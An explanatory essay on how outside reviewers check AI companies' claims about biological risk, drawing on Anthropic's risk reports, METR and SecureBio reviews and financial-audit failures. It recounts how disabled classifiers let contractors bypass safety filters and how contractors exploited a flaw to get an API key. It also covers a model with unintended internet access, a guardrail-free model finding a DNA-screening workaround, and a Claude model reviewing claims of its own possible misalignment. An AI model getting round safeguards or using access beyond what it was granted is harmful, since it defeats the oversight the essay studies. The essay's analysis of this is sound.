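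AAL-1 was the highest level that outside reviewers of AI companies were achieving when the proposal appeared in January 2026, which implies that many reviews fell short of it. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models. They want the most advanced companies to move soon to AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

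Deeper access can include the model's internals, the training process, records of decisions and computing use, and interviews with staff. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise material that no outsider may see. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, because a company could otherwise choose tests it will pass.

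They are wary of relying on conclusions after the facts have changed, since a company may change its model, or the software around it, within days of the auditors' visit. They would therefore have auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired once an assumption fails. A review should give this expiry condition as well as a date. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August, covered events only up to 15 July.

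The levels would help a reader who now sees only the word "independent". But they describe the auditors' access, and auditors with excellent access can still miss things. Several of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that review AI companies, so they have an interest in more audits. Their warning about "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole, proved apt within months.

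### A risk outside the scope

Anthropic described its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, as an assessment of its "activities as a whole", including models that it used only internally. It rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to get known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers as they occur) and manual vetting of users it exempted from those filters.

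At the time, the biological classifiers were off on the contractor platforms that the report had left out, which Anthropic calls its human-feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use kept them off for all of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people behind those 133 million exchanges, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the least expert attackers it worries about, and that such a person could probably have got hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

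*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, points out that the setting also disabled logging. A reviewer checking the classifier's records for these platforms would have found no alarms, whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous.

Anthropic disclosed all this in August and wrote that its earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It changed the February rating to "low". (In the same document it also raised its current rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", for unrelated reasons, and most of the press coverage was about that.)

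It is unclear how Anthropic found the gap. The Next Web, rud.is and Mowshowitz don't explain what led it to the setting. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outside tip led Anthropic to a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these models included Mythos Preview, again without the biological filters. All three sources treat the two problems as separate incidents, though given the timing, one investigation may have led to the other.

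It is also uncertain whether any outsider had reviewed the biology section. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a different part of the February report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy then in force required an outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic considered the report "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, gained the power to request a review only on 29 April and had not used it for the August report. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August places even the critical review that Claude wrote under the chapter on misalignment. None of this rules out another review of the February biology section, but citing the gap as an error that outside reviewers missed would require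 evidence that someone had asked them to look.

Whether a reviewer would have caught the error depends on which statement the reviewer had agreed to check. A reviewer comparing the report with the evidence Anthropic had collected for it would probably have approved it, because Anthropic had not thought of these platforms when it collected the evidence. A reviewer judging the reasoning would have had a better chance of catching the error, by asking who else could reach the models. To certify that the conclusion was true, a reviewer would have needed a list of every route to the models and a test of each one. A simple test might have been enough, such as using a contractor's account to send a harmless message designed to set off the filter.

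The February report devoted much of its analysis of these protected models to universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get a model past its safeguards. That analysis concerns whether an attacker can defeat the filters, and it assumes they are running. Mowshowitz says that if he heard someone had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that the person had avoided them entirely and hadn't needed a jailbreak.

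### What the search afterwards covered

Because Anthropic had no record of flagged messages, it had to review the transcripts it had kept. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

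This is decent evidence that ordinary contractors were not openly asking for help with weapons. It is weaker evidence about the attacker described in Anthropic's footnote, who gets hired as a red-teamer. That person's dangerous questions would look like part of the job, and they would be among the 378 transcripts of which staff read only 30. If 34 of those 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Staff might also not recognise misuse in the transcripts they read, since a red-teamer is supposed to ask for dangerous things. The whole search also depends on how often Claude Sonnet 5 overlooks a harmful message, which the accounts by The Next Web and rud.is do not give.

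Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic believes a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon only over weeks of repeated use. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use is more dangerous but doubts that short conversations are harmless. An attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

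Anthropic's better reason for raising the rating, even though the gap probably did no harm, is that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is sensible, because a company that overlooks 50,000 users for eleven months should become less confident that it has found everything else. Mowshowitz also describes an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Any reviewer who relied on the company's own list of its risks should also become less confident that nothing was missed.

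### Questions to put to a review statement

A typical review statement might read, "A panel of cleared experts independently reviewed the evaluation and found no material concerns." This is worded negatively, like an accountant's limited-assurance conclusion, but it lacks the summary of work that an accountant would have to include. It also doesn't identify the claim or the model version, or define "material". Until the panel says more, the safest reading is that some qualified people read something about the evaluation and did not object.

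The questions below would get more out of the panel. The answers are invented too, and none of them reveals anything hazardous.

| Question | Wording that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What exactly are you confirming? | "The published figures agree with the trial's records, and the trial supports the company's conclusion. We did not look for other evidence that the model is dangerous." |
| Which models and versions does this cover? | "We reviewed the public version and the version for vetted customers. We did not review models that only staff use." |
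| Which routes to the model did you check? | "The company gave us a list of nine routes, including those for contractors. We tested the filters on six. We cannot confirm that the list is complete." |
| What did you measure the claim against? | "We used the threshold in version 2 of the company's policy, dated 1 May. We have no opinion on whether that threshold is the right one." |
| What does the risk rating mean? | "By 'low' the company means less than one chance in 1,000 per year. We think the evidence supports 'below one in 100' and no more." |
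| How much work is behind your conclusion? | "Four of us spent three weeks on it. We regraded all 150 samples and reran the main analysis, but did not interview participants." |
| How sure are you? | "This is limited assurance. A fuller review could find material errors that we missed." |
| When does your conclusion expire? | "It applies to the system as it was on 1 October. It lapses if the company changes the model or the filters, or gives a new group access." |

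The question about routes is the most relevant to Anthropic's February report. An honest answer could have been "we did not ask". Readers would then at least have known that the rating depended on a list nobody outside the company had checked.

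## Check whether the reviewers saw the evidence and redid the analysis

One review panel might certify a claim after reading the company's report and finding it convincing. Another might certify the same claim after taking the graders' original notes, marking the samples again and recalculating the result, which auditors call re-performance. Both could truthfully write that they reviewed the evidence, but only the second would have noticed a sample that the graders got wrong.

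### Six depths of review

| What the reviewers do | Errors they could find | Errors they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public summary | A conclusion stronger than the published numbers; a threat model that a specialist finds implausible | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Read the unredacted report | Weak test design; a redaction that hides something important | Mistakes the authors didn't notice |
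| Question the authors | Undocumented choices; parts of the system missing from the report | Whatever the authors don't know or prefer not to mention |
| Inspect the raw records | Figures copied or counted wrongly; activity the report never mentions | Wrong grades that staff copied correctly |
| Redo the calculations and grading | Wrong grades; results that depend on one choice in the analysis | Flaws in the test itself |
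| Run new tests | Questions that were too easy; poor elicitation; untested versions of the model | Mistakes in the original trial's data |

A deeper review doesn't automatically cover what a shallower one does. A team that runs its own tests on a model may learn nothing about whether the company calculated its own trial results correctly. Full access to the records also doesn't help much in spotting a wrong threat model. A reviewer finds that kind of error by thinking about attackers, and a specialist with only the public summary may do this better than a statistician with all the files.

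Inspecting records and redoing the work are easy to confuse. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a sample, and a colleague copies the "fail" into a spreadsheet. Reviewers who compare the spreadsheet with the grading sheet will find that the two match. To catch the mistake, somebody has to look at the sample again.

Reading an unredacted report lets reviewers judge what the company removed from the public one. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they were material. This gives readers who can't see the missing passages an outside opinion on whether those passages matter. But the reviewers are still reading the company's account of its evidence, and that account may be wrong for reasons the company doesn't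 know about.

### Wirecard and the bank that nobody asked

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for online shops. In September 2018 it replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from countries where it had no licence to operate. It said that it passed customers there to partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and Manila, and that these firms paid its share into escrow accounts that a trustee held for it. By the end of 2019 those accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet.

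EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for a decade. The standard way for auditors to check that money in a bank exists is to write to the bank themselves and have it reply directly to them, so that the client never handles the answer. The Financial Times reported that, for the 2016 to 2018 accounts, EY did not do this with OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. EY instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

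The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and investors betting against the shares published their own accusations. In 2019 the newspaper obtained internal documents from whistleblowers. Some of the documents listed customers whose payments the Dubai partner supposedly handled, so reporters contacted the customers. Many had never heard of the partner, and others had already closed. The reporters had far less access than EY, but they checked the company's list with people the company didn't control.

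This did Wirecard little harm for a long time. The German financial regulator banned new bets against the shares for two months in 2019 and filed a criminal complaint against two of the reporters. Wirecard could point to its audited accounts. In October 2019, under pressure from investors, its supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit.

KPMG published its report in April 2020. It could not determine whether the partners' revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed, because it had been unable to obtain the transaction data and trustee's records it needed. Six days earlier, Wirecard had announced that the audit had found no evidence of balance-sheet manipulation. That conclusion was very weak, because KPMG had not seen the records that would have contained such evidence.

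By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020, while EY was auditing the 2019 accounts, the banks told it directly that the documents showing the balances were fake. Wirecard disclosed on 18 June that EY could not find sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion, admitted four days later that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on 25 June. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Some of the forged papers carried the names of junior bank employees, one of whom was dismissed and another suspended, so even a letter from a real bank clerk would not have been enough to confirm the balances.

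APAS, the German audit regulator, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. A separate investigation for the German parliament, led by the auditor Martin Wambach, had found that EY missed signs of fraud and accepted what Wirecard's executives told it on important questions.

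EY said in its defence that it had faced an elaborate fraud involving several parties in several countries, and that even a very thorough audit may not uncover such collusion. That is true in general, and forged documents can be convincing. But auditors seek confirmation directly from banks because clients can forge documents, and this fraud collapsed within about a week of the banks' replies.

The same weakness matters even if an AI company is honest. If the team that ran a biology trial also prepares the spreadsheet, chooses the sample transcripts and explains the odd results, the reviewers are checking the team's work against the team's own account. The reviewers could instead export the model's answers from the logging system themselves, ask the outside laboratory for its copy of the data, or pick a few participants at random and ask what they did. None of this requires publishing anything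 hazardous, and most of it would take only days.

### What METR could find, and how

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. The claim isn't about biology, but the review is still a good example because METR explains what it saw and separates its opinion of the evidence from its opinion of the conclusion.

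Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The central question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its published summary was that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

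METR received a confidential document with the survey's questions and details of the follow-up, and could ask Anthropic's staff further questions in a shared Slack channel. In that correspondence it learned that one of the five had never directly answered. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be right, but the accurate result was 15 answers and one blank. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review. Assuming Anthropic would correct the text, METR also prepared an updated version, where the issue appears only in a footnote and an appendix. METR recommends the original. Someone who read only the update's summary would learn that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

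A worse problem than the blank answer was that the survey's most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk, they would all have ticked that box and Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model needed a stricter safety level, and the main question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards reassuring answers.

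METR had a similar worry about the follow-up, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk. If staff had misread the question equally often in both directions, correcting only the alarming answers would make the survey results more reassuring than the staff's real opinions, even if nobody pressured anyone. METR saw no reason to think there had been strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations.

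| METR's finding | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it | Reading Anthropic's argument |
| One participant never answered the main question | Corresponding with Anthropic |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Seeing the survey questions |
| The wording might have encouraged reassuring answers | Seeing the survey questions |
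| The risk was very low anyway | METR's own tests, and months of public use of the model |

The first objection is probably the most important, and anyone could have made it from the published text. If AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while humans only chose the direction of research, progress might still become dangerously fast. METR's access to secret material instead helped it discover that a sentence in the report was inaccurate, which careful reading alone would not have shown.

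METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because it had other evidence. It had measured the model on its own software tasks, though not for this review, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR writes that without this evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical. Reviewers of secret biology evaluations will often lack such evidence. Months of public use without an attack are weak evidence of safety, because an attack would be very rare in any case, and reviewers without their own tests would have to choose between accepting inadequate evidence and withholding approval.

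METR also didn't redo the analysis. It didn't survey the staff again or read the full follow-up conversations, and it learned about the missing answer from Anthropic. The process took about seven weeks, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. Asking a less forthcoming company the same questions might not have exposed the error.

### Working from public evidence

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 itself, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The card's chapter on autonomous AI research has a section on external testing, but its chapter on chemical and biological risk does not. Outside critics who had only this public document examined the finding that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. They agreed that it probably was, but found several weaknesses in Anthropic's argument.

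The finding depended heavily on the judgement of a few people. The critics thought that fewer than ten experts might have worked on the most important tests, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. Specialists can reasonably disagree on this question. Suppose 20% of qualified chemists would have judged the model to be over the threshold. A panel of three would include none of them about 51% of the time (0.8 cubed), compared with 11% for a panel of ten.

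The critics also compared the resources that people and the model received in one automated test, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A million tokens cost $50 at Anthropic's price for Fable 5.1, and the critics valued a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Those prices alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, but that leaves out the cost of the graphics processor.

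Cost is a rough way to compare a person with a machine, and an equal budget wouldn't necessarily be the right one. The question for the threshold is whether the model would have done much better with a larger budget. The critics therefore asked Anthropic to raise the limit, publish scores at several budgets, or explain why it had chosen this one. Their objection fails if the score levels off before a million tokens, but if it is still climbing at that point, the test has understated what a patient attacker could get from the model. The card doesn't give outsiders enough information to check this, though Anthropic could do so in an afternoon.

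The critics also could not find out how far the experts disagreed, whether another group would have given the same marks, or whether the card summarised the experts' comments fairly. The critics' agreement with Anthropic means that the published evidence, if accurate, supports the finding. They were uneasy about this and called for an independent check. As a minimum, they proposed an arrangement described in SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report, in which an outside assessor gets all the non-public data behind the determination, can ask follow-up questions, and publishes a conclusion about the risk.

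Ho and Berg help explain why public evidence is so limiting here. They found that, of all the biological tests then in use, only benchmarks had published results that outsiders could clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. The Mythos 5.1 finding rested mainly on red-teaming and other work with experts, so the most important evidence was also the hardest for outsiders to judge.

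### What a fuller report lets outsiders check

Better reporting would narrow this gap without giving anyone special access. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which draws on consultations with 23 experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society, provides a reporting checklist mainly for benchmarks. A report that follows it would state the exact model version tested, the active safeguards, the number of questions and test runs, the uncertainty in the scores, and how human experts performed and under what conditions.

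Each of these makes a particular mistake easier to see. If a company tested only a version that refuses dangerous questions, a low score may measure its refusals instead of its knowledge. If human graders marked the answers, the company should say how often they agreed, since a three-point gap between two models means little when graders disagree on a tenth of the answers. If an AI did the marking, readers should learn whether anyone compared its marks with those of human graders. Companies also alter public tests. For its report on o3, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of one laboratory benchmark into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with earlier ones unless they knew exactly what had changed.

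The checklist's questions about interpretation are less common in scientific papers and at least as useful. They cover how long the company had to think about the results before it released the model, and whether anyone involved disagreed with the conclusion. If a company answers "two days" and "yes, two of our five biologists," outsiders learn something that a confidence interval wouldn't show them.

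STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, and it says explicitly that it does not measure the quality of the tests or of the conclusions drawn from them. A company could complete every item and still have graded the answers wrongly, or it could lie. STREAM cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut the pollution while it lasted. Even very detailed reports of those tests would not have revealed the cheating. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the difference between emissions in the test and on the road by driving the cars with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust.

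### New tests by outsiders

SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test that many companies use, does the equivalent for AI models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a model that OpenAI released to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions during the assessment and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. One version was also "railfree", meaning it had no trained tendency to refuse.

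On three of four benchmarks of biological knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, and it beat every individual human expert on all four. It improved most over OpenAI's previous flagship on questions so specialised that only a handful of people in the world know the answers, scoring 68%, about nine percentage points higher. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks, such as rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. Its versions achieved 82% of the original tools' performance on average. SecureBio's own virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians also questioned the railfree version at length. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on work that could be used for good or harm, though a person still had to make up for its weak judgement.

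The results depended heavily on which version SecureBio tested. One task was to get past the screening that commercial DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version without guardrails set a new high score, reliably finding a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for launch refused to try. A review with access only to the launch version would have recorded no ability, and readers could not have known whether the model was unable to do the task or had refused.

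After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards too. The model answered 99% of harmless biological questions properly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. This kind of finding is useful because it concerns the product people were using and could not have come from the company's records of its own tests.

SecureBio did not set out to regrade OpenAI's own evaluations, so its results do not show whether those evaluations were right. It also relied on OpenAI to tell it which version it was testing, and reports scores for one that "was stated to be" the likely launch version. Companies often adjust a model shortly before release. Repeating a few of the tests on the released product would take little work and would confirm whether SecureBio had tested the right version.

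SecureBio says it follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. It says it asks developers for model versions as close as possible to the product and for versions without safeguards, states which it used for each test, and warns readers if its access was inadequate. It also says it chooses its own methods, controls the analysis, and does not let developers remove a result because it is unfavourable. It withholds hazardous material but says whether the omission affects the conclusion. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, including funding.

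Under rules it set itself, SecureBio shares some of its questions with nobody and compares a model's scores on these with the model's scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the questions other people have seen, it may have been trained on them. SecureBio also promises to publish corrections when it finds errors in its reports, which few companies' reviewers have offered to do.

These are good rules for running new tests, but the requirements SecureBio lists do not include repeating the developer's analysis. An evaluator could meet all of them, find the model very capable, and never learn that the company had miscounted the successes in its own trial. A reader who sees "AEF-1" on a review should therefore still ask whether anyone looked at that trial.

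### A reviewer with the run of the company

Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's own model, may have had wider access to the company's internal records than any other reviewer in 2026. It spent 24 minutes checking part of the August risk report, after Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that Claude's review first disclosed a conflict of interest ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models"), then called the section candid and largely faithful before criticising it.

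Claude's first criticism was that part of the text was too reassuring. The second was that the report relied on a system for keeping certain material out of the training data, even though that system had failed repeatedly and let some evaluations through. The third was that Anthropic had redacted the whole account of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

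Some of these criticisms required more access than others. The public report describes the failures of the training-data system in a later chapter. Mowshowitz points out that the filters had been wrongly configured for several generations of models without anyone noticing, and that earlier attempts to keep the same transcripts out had also failed. A patient outsider could have made a similar objection by comparing the two chapters, but could not have judged the redacted incident. Claude also disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk rating. STREAM asks companies to report this kind of disagreement, but Anthropic's staff had left it out of their own draft.

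A model can search a great many messages in twenty-four minutes, which is very little time for a human reviewer. This looks like a promising way to find contradictions between a report and the records behind it. A company could do the same with its biology chapters, which have millions of raw transcripts and only a handful of human reviewers. Anthropic had already used another Claude model to search the contractors' conversations after discovering the classifier gap.

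The conflict of interest is harder to deal with than an ordinary one, because a Claude model was reviewing a section on whether Claude models might secretly be misaligned. It would be a reasonably good reviewer if they are not misaligned and a bad one if they are, but its approval would look much the same in either case. Its criticisms are easier to trust than its praise, because Anthropic could check them against its own records and had no obvious reason to welcome them. The problem is milder in biology, since a model has less reason to mislead anyone about whether a technician graded a sample correctly. But it might still underestimate its own abilities or overlook the same things as the Claude models that helped with the original work. A model from another developer would avoid some of these problems, but Anthropic would have to be willing to give a competitor's product access to its Slack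 messages.

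## Check who chose, paid and could restrain the reviewers

In 1997 Arthur Andersen's auditors found about $51 million of errors in Enron's accounts and asked the company to correct them. Enron refused. The errors equalled nearly half of its reported $105 million profit, but Andersen judged them immaterial and approved the accounts. The auditors had enough skill and access to discover the problem, but they did not report it, which is the other half of DeAngelo's definition.

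### How a reviewer comes to keep quiet

The company under review usually chooses the reviewers, and that choice can influence the verdict without any bribery. Suppose ten people are qualified to judge a biology trial and three of them would object to the company's conclusion. A panel of three picked at random would include at least one objector 71% of the time. In such a small field, a company that knows everyone's views could pick three who agree with it, and all three would be giving their honest opinion.

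AI reviewers who hope for repeat work have the same reason as financial auditors to go easy on a client. Only a handful of companies need their AI models reviewed for biological risk, so a reviewer could lose much of the market if two or three of those companies considered the reviewer difficult.

Unpaid reviewers usually want something too. A research group may depend on companies for early access to models and internal data, and its staff may owe their reputations to having seen what others haven't. A company can withdraw that access simply by not inviting the group back.

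A government that reviews its own secret work also controls who may read that work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and that an appeals board could not second-guess the reasons for refusing one. A consultant who loses a clearance may also lose other jobs that require it, so a consultant who annoys the agency could lose far more than one fee.

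Some confidentiality agreements protect hazardous details but also let the client approve the reviewers' text or delay it until the model is already on sale. A client may never use this power, and Anthropic did not when METR reviewed its February report. But reviewers who know about it may still soften their wording in advance.

Friendship can also restrain reviewers, and it is harder to address in a contract. Biosecurity specialists train in the same laboratories, meet at the same conferences and sometimes hope to work for the companies they review. A reviewer who finds a former colleague's mistake may prefer to tell the colleague privately rather than publish it. The company may then correct the analysis, which is useful, but the public will still think the original work was sound.

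### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other 240 stayed under the old system.

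| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who checked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineers who remeasured a random sample |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for the most accurate auditors, from the second year |

Duflo and colleagues also sent engineers to remeasure pollution at factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Their readings clustered just below the limit, where a factory would comply without looking suspiciously clean.

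Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform probably did not work only by bringing in better auditors.

The factories then polluted less. In a survey at the end of the experiment, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, about the distance from the 50th to the 42nd percentile on a bell curve. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports probably achieved more in Gujarat than they would have where nobody acted on them.

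The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the factories got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together. The fixed fee was also higher than most factories had been paying, so auditors could afford to take proper measurements. The accuracy bonus began a year later, which hints at its separate effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real. A company therefore can't cite the study as evidence that central payment or random assignment would work alone.

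Applying this to AI biology requires another guess. An engineer can measure a chimney again, but no instrument measures whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous help. The closest equivalent to a back-check would be to regrade a random sample of a trial's results, which would hold reviewers to account for their grading but not for their judgement of the threat.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

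### Andersen's dissenter

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to keep it. They talked about Enron's aggressive accounting and the conflict of interest of its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who ran partnerships that did business with the company. One of the partners noted afterwards that fees could reach $100 million a year.

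Andersen's Professional Standards Group, made up of technical experts, advised its auditors on difficult questions. One member, Carl Bass, had objected since late 1999 to how Enron accounted for some of its deals with Fastow's partnerships. At Andersen, unlike at its main rivals, the partners in charge of a client could overrule this group, and those auditing Enron did. Bass later told congressional investigators that the audit team's memos recorded him as agreeing to accounting treatments he had opposed. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron work. Richard Causey, the Enron chief accounting officer with whom Bass had clashed, had come to Enron from Andersen.

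Investors saw a clean audit opinion from Andersen and had no way to learn that one of the firm's own experts disagreed. Someone judging a review of a secret AI-biology evaluation should ask whether any reviewer dissented, and whether a dissenter could have said so publicly.

In November 2001, Enron cut nearly $600 million from its past profits, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Andersen's staff had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little remained of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

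### Whether reputation keeps reviewers honest

Many economists and judges had thought that something like this could not happen. They reasoned that an auditor's reputation is part of what every client pays for, so an auditor with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk it for one. Judge Frank Easterbrook used this argument in 1990 when he rejected a fraud claim against the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. He wrote that two years' fees could not approach what the firm would lose if people thought it would "muffle a client's fraud".

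The argument fits Andersen well as a firm. Enron brought in around 0.6% of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. But David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron audit, had built his career on Enron. He stood to lose a great deal by offending it, while the damage from approving bad accounts would fall on all 85,000 people at Andersen, and only if somebody found out.

The firm had also had a warning in June 2001, when it paid a $7 million fine over its audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm's auditors had found misstatements in the accounts, agreed with the company on a plan to write them off over several years, and approved the accounts anyway. The fine did little visible harm to the firm's business.

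If investors had relied on Andersen's approval, they should have valued its other clients less once they learned the firm was unreliable. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that Andersen's other large clients lost roughly 2% of their value relative to the market in the days after the firm admitted in January 2002 that it had shredded documents. Clients of its Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost more.

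Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) doubt this reading in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*. Andersen audited many energy companies, whose shares were falling on the same days for other reasons. After allowing for this, they found little sign of a reputation effect. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006) instead studied Andersen's indictment that March and found that its clients' shares fell, and fell further where investors had more reason to doubt the auditor's independence. Investors probably put some value on Andersen's reputation, but the evidence that they valued it highly is weak.

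Even a large effect would show only that reputation is worth something to clients after a failure comes to light. Reputation restrains a reviewer beforehand only if the reviewer thinks exposure is likely enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping quiet about an error brings a reviewer $10 million in future work, and that exposure would cost the reviewer $100 million. With a 50% chance of exposure, the expected loss from silence is $50 million, which outweighs the gain. With a 5% chance, the expected loss is only $5 million, so the reviewer profits on average by keeping quiet. The problems in Enron's accounts eventually came to light because the company ran out of cash. A wrong verdict on a secret biology trial might never be exposed by events in this way, so reputation is likely to be a weaker restraint there than it was for Andersen.

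Credit ratings had a similar problem. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for judging how safe a bond was, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched about four years before S&P, and *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared their ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. S&P's ratings rose to match once it charged issuers too. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it eventually downgraded 83% of them, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. Bad models and falling house prices also contributed to that failure, so the bond study is clearer evidence of how payment affects ratings.

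### Who pays Anthropic's evaluators

Until September 2026, outside reviewers mostly worked on a single model or report at a time. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, much as bank regulators station examiners in large banks. Anthropic set out its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, on terms that differ considerably.

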